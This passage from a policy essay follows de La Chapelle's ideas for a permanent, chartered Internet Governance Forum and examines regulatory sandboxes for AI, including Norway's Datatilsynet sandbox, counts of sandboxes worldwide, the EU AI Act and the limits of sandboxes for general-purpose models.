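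Some government officials were comfortable with the role he proposed. One was Juan Fernández of Cuba's communications ministry, a panellist in the session covered by Digital Watch's *Open Forum #15 Building Bridges for WSIS Plus a Multistakeholder Dialogue* (2025), who had been sceptical when governments created the IGF. Fernández wanted the forum to frame problems and the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to give governments a place to take decisions. That division works only if governments hear what is said at the forum, but when Fernández asked for a show of hands in Riyadh, government representatives were, in his words, "as usual, a minority".

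Vittorio Bertola, another veteran of the working group, said the founders had been naive to think that bringing everyone together would solve economic and social problems. Companies that could profit from closing off parts of the internet did so, he said, because the forum had "no stick" to stop them. He concluded that governments now needed hard rules for global businesses. De La Chapelle did not want the IGF to have enforcement powers, and his reforms would not have given it any.

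### Too many forums

A stronger IGF might also duplicate work done elsewhere. In its *Oral statement AI scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI governance* (2025), the digital rights group Access Now asked governments to keep the new dialogue from overlapping with existing forums, particularly the IGF. The IGF already discusses AI, so either body could cause the overlap.

Duplicate processes burden small delegations most. In the IGF's *WS 343 Revamping decision making in digital governance* (2025), Jennifer Chung, who works for the registry of the .asia domain, said that many governments in Asia and the Pacific have small teams with wide portfolios and cannot follow every process. At the open forum, Fernández showed a chart from *Governing AI for Humanity* in which most countries, mainly in the global South, were missing from some or all of the listed AI initiatives.

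De La Chapelle responded by proposing to connect the forums. The Global Dialogue, for example, could consult people through the national and regional IGFs instead of building its own network. That would save some effort, but a small ministry would still have two meetings to attend. Renata Mielli wanted to go further and have the IGF host, or at least coordinate, the whole discussion of digital governance. This would do more to reduce the number of meetings, but only if governments agreed to move their AI discussions to the IGF.

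### Rules for an informal forum

De La Chapelle had warned that UN procedures could ruin the IGF, but he still wanted it to have a charter. He thought a charter could clarify the role of each part of the forum while keeping it as flexible as possible. He wanted a multistakeholder group to work on the charter so that governments would not negotiate the forum's internal rules among themselves. At the workshop on digital governance, Cancio and Jordan Carter, who works with a coalition of technical organisations, similarly argued that the governments' text should stay general and leave improvements to the IGF community. Cancio warned that getting what you wish for can sometimes be dangerous.

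National and regional IGFs are the hardest case. Chung argued that they work because they are independent and have no hierarchy, and that prescriptive rules would spoil them. Bertola gave an example of what can happen without rules. He said that the Italian government took control of the national IGF around 2018 or 2019, that a politician used it for self-promotion, and that it then did not meet for several years. Requiring these forums to meet regularly and to keep any one group from taking control would make them only slightly less informal, and would have given the Italians a rule to appeal to.

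Funding creates a similar tension. In Riyadh, Cerf proposed making the IGF a permanent part of the UN's economic and social department, with about $3 million a year in regular funding. That would relieve the secretariat, but it would also tie the forum more closely to the UN procedures that de La Chapelle distrusted. He listed independence from the UN among the questions for the charter but did not say how independent the forum should be.

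### Permanence in December 2025

Kleinwächter's forecast was too gloomy. Governments did reach consensus, and the IGF became permanent.

De La Chapelle had supported making the forum permanent but ranked it below the other changes, and it may matter more than he suggested. Carter argued that permanence lets people invest time and money in the forum because they no longer wonder whether it will survive. Drake believed participants would also take on harder subjects once they stopped fearing for the mandate. In the forum's early years, they were so nervous that they could hardly discuss who controlled the internet's critical resources.

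But even when a forum is permanent, it can be unclear what it should produce, who runs each part of it and how its work reaches governments. De La Chapelle had wanted the December decision to launch a review of those questions in 2026, led by a multistakeholder group.

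## Regulatory sandboxes as a way to build trust between regulators, companies and the public

Regulatory sandboxes were the most concrete method De La Chapelle promoted for AI. A sandbox needs only one regulator and a few companies willing to take part, while his plans for the IGF needed the consent of most of the world's governments. He moderated a session on sandboxes at the December 2024 forum, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #35 Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet* (2024), and spoke from the floor at another in June 2025.

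### Testing rules and testing technology

Programmers use the word "sandbox" for a closed environment where code can run without damaging the rest of a system. Britain's financial regulator borrowed the idea in 2015 for new financial products, and other regulators later applied it to AI. De La Chapelle compared a sandbox to a computer with no internet connection, on which someone can safely test malware.

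In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority and a group of companies work out how existing or planned rules apply to a technology. In an operational sandbox, participants get data, software or computing power and find out how well the technology works. Suppose a company has software that predicts which hospital patients will miss their appointments. In a regulatory sandbox, participants might examine whether privacy law lets the hospital use patients' postcodes to make these predictions. In an operational one, the company would get a protected set of past appointments and check how often the predictions were right. Some sandboxes do both, and de La Chapelle thought most fell somewhere between the two.

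Adam Zable, a researcher at the GovLab, told the 2024 session that South Korea can temporarily lift certain regulations for sandbox participants. De La Chapelle said that lifting rules was optional, in reply to the common assumption that a sandbox suspends the law. He gave the example of Brazil's data protection authority, which wanted to learn how one article of its privacy law applied to AI. A regulator can also run a sandbox before a law on the subject exists, while officials are drafting one, or afterwards to test compliance.

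### Norway's sandbox from start to finish

The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) describes several sandboxes, of which the one run by Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Datatilsynet opened it in 2020 to explore the broad question of how organisations can build AI that uses personal data lawfully. It accepted only AI projects in the first three rounds and later added other problems, such as complex data sharing.

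An internal group from several disciplines interviewed every applicant. Outside advisers, including the equality ombud and a union for technical professionals, judged how much each project would benefit the public, and Datatilsynet's management made the final choice.

One start-up in the sandbox, Finterai, wanted to train software to detect money laundering. Such software learns better from the transactions of many banks than from those of one, but privacy rules prevent banks from pooling them. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), Finterai used the sandbox to explore federated learning, in which each bank trains the model on its own customers' data and shares only what the model has learned. The company and the regulator worked through who was responsible for the data, how to minimise the amount the system used and how to secure it.

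Datatilsynet let companies keep any intellectual property they brought to its sandbox. The companies built safeguards for the public into their products. Another participant, Secure Practice, wanted to profile employees' cybersecurity habits to offer them suitable training, and it used anonymisation so that the results would not directly identify individuals.

Each completed project produced a public report. Thiago Moraes, who researches sandboxes and works for Brazil's data protection authority, said in June 2025 that Datatilsynet wrote these reports itself and checked with participants that they contained nothing confidential. When companies write the report, he said, the knowledge often stays inside the regulator.

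Only the regulatory guidance changed. In 2023 Datatilsynet published advice and checklists on transparency in AI, based on its sandbox projects. It could have done little more on its own, because the underlying privacy law comes from the EU. Consultants who evaluated the sandbox that year found that it had met participants' needs, but recommended more technical expertise, more detailed final reports and faster project approval.

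### Mistrust and early dialogue

Near the end of the June 2025 session, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* (2025), de La Chapelle disclosed that he worked for the organisers. He said two important words, one of them "mistrust", were missing from the discussion because people did not dare to use them. He said "a huge amount of mistrust" had built up among governments, companies and civil society over the previous twenty years. He thought sandboxes made dialogue possible, particularly when it started very early, and said some countries were using them to understand a sector as well as to check compliance.

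De La Chapelle also spoke of anxiety about sandboxes themselves. The method was still unsettled, organisations were not used to working this way, and people were unsure who should lead or how to divide responsibilities. He thought the European Commission's work on the details was helping, as was the Global Sandboxes Forum, which the Datasphere Initiative had set up so that practitioners could compare experiences.

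De La Chapelle gave no evidence that mistrust had grown over twenty years. Natalie Cohen of the OECD then cited a survey in which about 41% of respondents trusted governments to regulate new technologies appropriately. That is low, but a single figure cannot show a trend, and it doesn't cover trust in companies.

His remarks in 2024 give a better reason to talk early, which is that each side is ignorant of what the other knows. Regulators can see only the products that companies have made public. Developers entering a new field may not know its rules. He described meeting people who were building AI models and discussing medical uses, apparently unaware of how much law already covered medical devices. A conversation at that stage is cheap, because the developer can still change the design and the regulator has not yet taken a public position. (The second half of that is an inference. He stressed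 early dialogue without explaining at length why the timing matters.)

De La Chapelle had worked in much the same way on domain names, where his network's contact group spent its first three years mostly building trust. In 2024 he called sandboxing very close to the multistakeholder approach and a way to bring it into national rule-making. A regulator who takes part in a sandbox can apply the results directly, whereas the network's volunteers had to wait for ICANN to put their definition of abuse into its contracts.

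But the regulator's power also makes companies wary. Katerina Yordanova, a legal researcher at the University of Leuven, told the 2024 session that firms in Eastern Europe were very unwilling to explain their systems to regulators because they expected the information to be used against them. They also worried about losing trade secrets to other participants. De La Chapelle had also raised the problem of trade secrets. He suggested borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a buyer inspects confidential accounts in a closed room, but admitted that it is hard to write rules for an idea someone gets from seeing another firm's work.

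A sandbox needs some trust before it can build more. Lithuania planned to spend a few weeks preparing officials and companies together before its sandbox began. Yordanova's project in Bulgaria offered firms data sets that already complied with privacy law, which gave them a reason to join even if they doubted the regulator. Such measures may persuade a nervous company to take part, but they will do less to persuade one whose product probably breaks the law.

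De La Chapelle's argument is weakest on civil society. He named three parties to the mistrust, but sandboxes have mostly brought together only governments and companies. The Datasphere Initiative wrote in February 2025 that no sandbox it had studied actively engaged civil society as a key stakeholder, and in July 2026 it still described sandboxes as largely involving business and government. Moraes wanted the people affected by an AI system to have a role before, during and after the tests. If they have no role, a campaigner who already distrusts both regulators and companies may see a sandbox as a private meeting between them. De La Chapelle's domain-name group had included civil society, and its participation is the part of his earlier practice that has carried over least to sandboxes.

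### Counting sandboxes and their results

The Datasphere Initiative counted AI sandboxes twice. De La Chapelle belonged to the team behind the first report. The second does not list him.

| | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI sandboxes | 31 | 90 |
| Countries | 23 | 39 |
| Level | National only | 72 national, 11 local, 7 multi-country |
| What qualifies | An explicit focus on AI or data-driven technology, including sandboxes still in preparation | Any sandbox where participants test AI, even among other technologies or under another name |
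| Regulatory | 24 | 49 |
| Operational | 2 | 23 |
| Hybrid | 5, including uncategorised | 18 |

The count rose from 31 to 90 sandboxes in eighteen months, mostly because of wider counting rules and further searching. Launch dates in the Datasphere Initiative's second report show that 69 of the 90 already existed at the end of 2024. The first count also included plans, and only 12 of its 31 sandboxes were in operation. Its breakdown by type is unreliable, since the accompanying table lists four operational sandboxes instead of two. In December 2024, de La Chapelle said that more than 70 countries had used sandboxes in some form, a figure that must rest on an even broader definition.

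Few results from regulatory sandboxes have been measured. The most useful one for companies comes from finance, where at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first British cohort received investment during the sandbox or soon after. However, the regulator had selected those firms, and investors might have backed them anyway. For AI, the available evidence is the Norwegian evaluation and some activity figures, such as the 30 applications that companies had tested in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox by May 2026. None of this evidence measures trust. A regulator could measure it fairly simply by asking participants and outsiders the same questions before and after a sandbox.

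If the British figure reflects an effect of the sandbox, it also supports the common objection that admission gives some firms an advantage over their competitors. De La Chapelle raised this objection in 2024 when discussing what happens after a sandbox closes. Brazil's authority had room for only three of its 17 applicants. Publishing the exit reports, as Norway did, gives the other companies the legal answers but not the regulator's attention or the prestige of taking part.

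### Cost, legal authority and borders

Brazil also shows how demanding a sandbox can be for a small regulator. When Moraes described the preparations in 2024, the authority was three years old, and its innovation unit had four people who also had to follow blockchain and other technologies. The authority consulted the public in 2023, invited applications in 2025 and relied on a university for technical expertise. Cohen said the OECD was sometimes called in to fix a sandbox that wasn't working. De La Chapelle thought every government would eventually need a central team to help its regulators run sandboxes. He also saw a risk for officials, because sandboxes are meant to make the law more predictable but their own outcome is uncertain, and whoever launches one may get the blame.

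Some regulators do not know whether they are allowed to set up a sandbox. Morine Amutorine, who leads the Datasphere Initiative's work in Africa, said in 2025 that many wanted one before they had considered what legal basis they would use. She encouraged them to share costs with regulators in other affected sectors.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. In 2024, the speakers gave the deadline as 2026. Small companies can join for free. Participants can get a written exit report, which authorities must take "positively into account" in later checks. Those who follow the sandbox's terms in good faith have some protection from administrative fines, but no general exemption from the law.

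Requiring countries to set up sandboxes does not ensure that they have the staff or enthusiasm to do it. Yordanova warned that preparation alone could take a country with no experience more than a year or two, and the map in the July 2026 report shows AI sandboxes of any kind in only 14 of the 27 member states. De La Chapelle asked her whether the Act explained why a sandbox was worth having or just required one. He said advocates of multistakeholder governance had the same problem, because they often told people to use the approach without showing them how. She answered that the case for sandboxes had not been made to companies, or even to some regulators.

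Sandboxes are harder to run across borders. Only seven of the 90 AI sandboxes involve several countries, and even these may just admit foreign companies to a common programme. A full cross-border sandbox requires regulators to test together, share information or recognise each other's results. Britain and Singapore have begun something like this for AI in finance. Alex Moltzau of the European AI Office expected joint sandboxes within the EU, where countries already share a law. Elsewhere, a company that satisfies one country's regulator usually has to start again with the next.

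De La Chapelle presented sandboxes as a method for the national level, and "not necessarily" for the global one. That limit is sensible, but it means his most practical proposal for AI did not address the cross-border conflicts he had spent most of his career on. In the earlier example of the rejected job applicant, a sandbox in her country could examine the hiring system but could not oblige the foreign developer to hand over its test results.

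### The most capable general models

Sandboxes are good at finding problems with a particular use of AI. In the AI Airlock, a British sandbox for medical AI, real-world testing of one platform showed that users relied too heavily on its output, a problem that might not have appeared in earlier tests. Singapore's assurance sandbox pairs companies that have deployed generative AI with specialist testers, who look for invented facts, bias, leaked data and vulnerability to malicious prompts.

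A general model has no fixed list of uses, so a regulator could test one thoroughly as a hospital assistant and learn nothing about whether it would help someone attack a power grid. Testers can look for dangerous abilities directly, and an earlier Singaporean sandbox brought large developers together to agree on standard evaluations for language models. But if a test finds such an ability, someone has to decide whether the developer may release the model or keep training it, and a voluntary sandbox has no power to do that. A programme of three to six months is also a poor fit for a model that its developer keeps updating. The organisers of the Singapore assurance pilot concluded that testing could not be a one-off even for ordinary applications.

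In AI development, "sandbox" also means an isolated computing environment where developers put AI agents so that their actions cannot affect outside systems. Isolation makes agents easier to oversee, but the Datasphere Initiative, citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, notes that it is not always possible when an agent has to act in the real world to be useful. De La Chapelle's description of a sandbox assumed that the effects of an experiment would stay inside it.

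He did not claim in either session that sandboxes could control the most capable models. They might still help with a problem he did identify, which is that officials write rules for the products they can see while companies are building others. A developer that showed regulators an unreleased model would give them time to prepare, but it would also reveal its most valuable secret to the people who might stop it from selling the product. That would take more trust than any of the sandboxes described here has needed.
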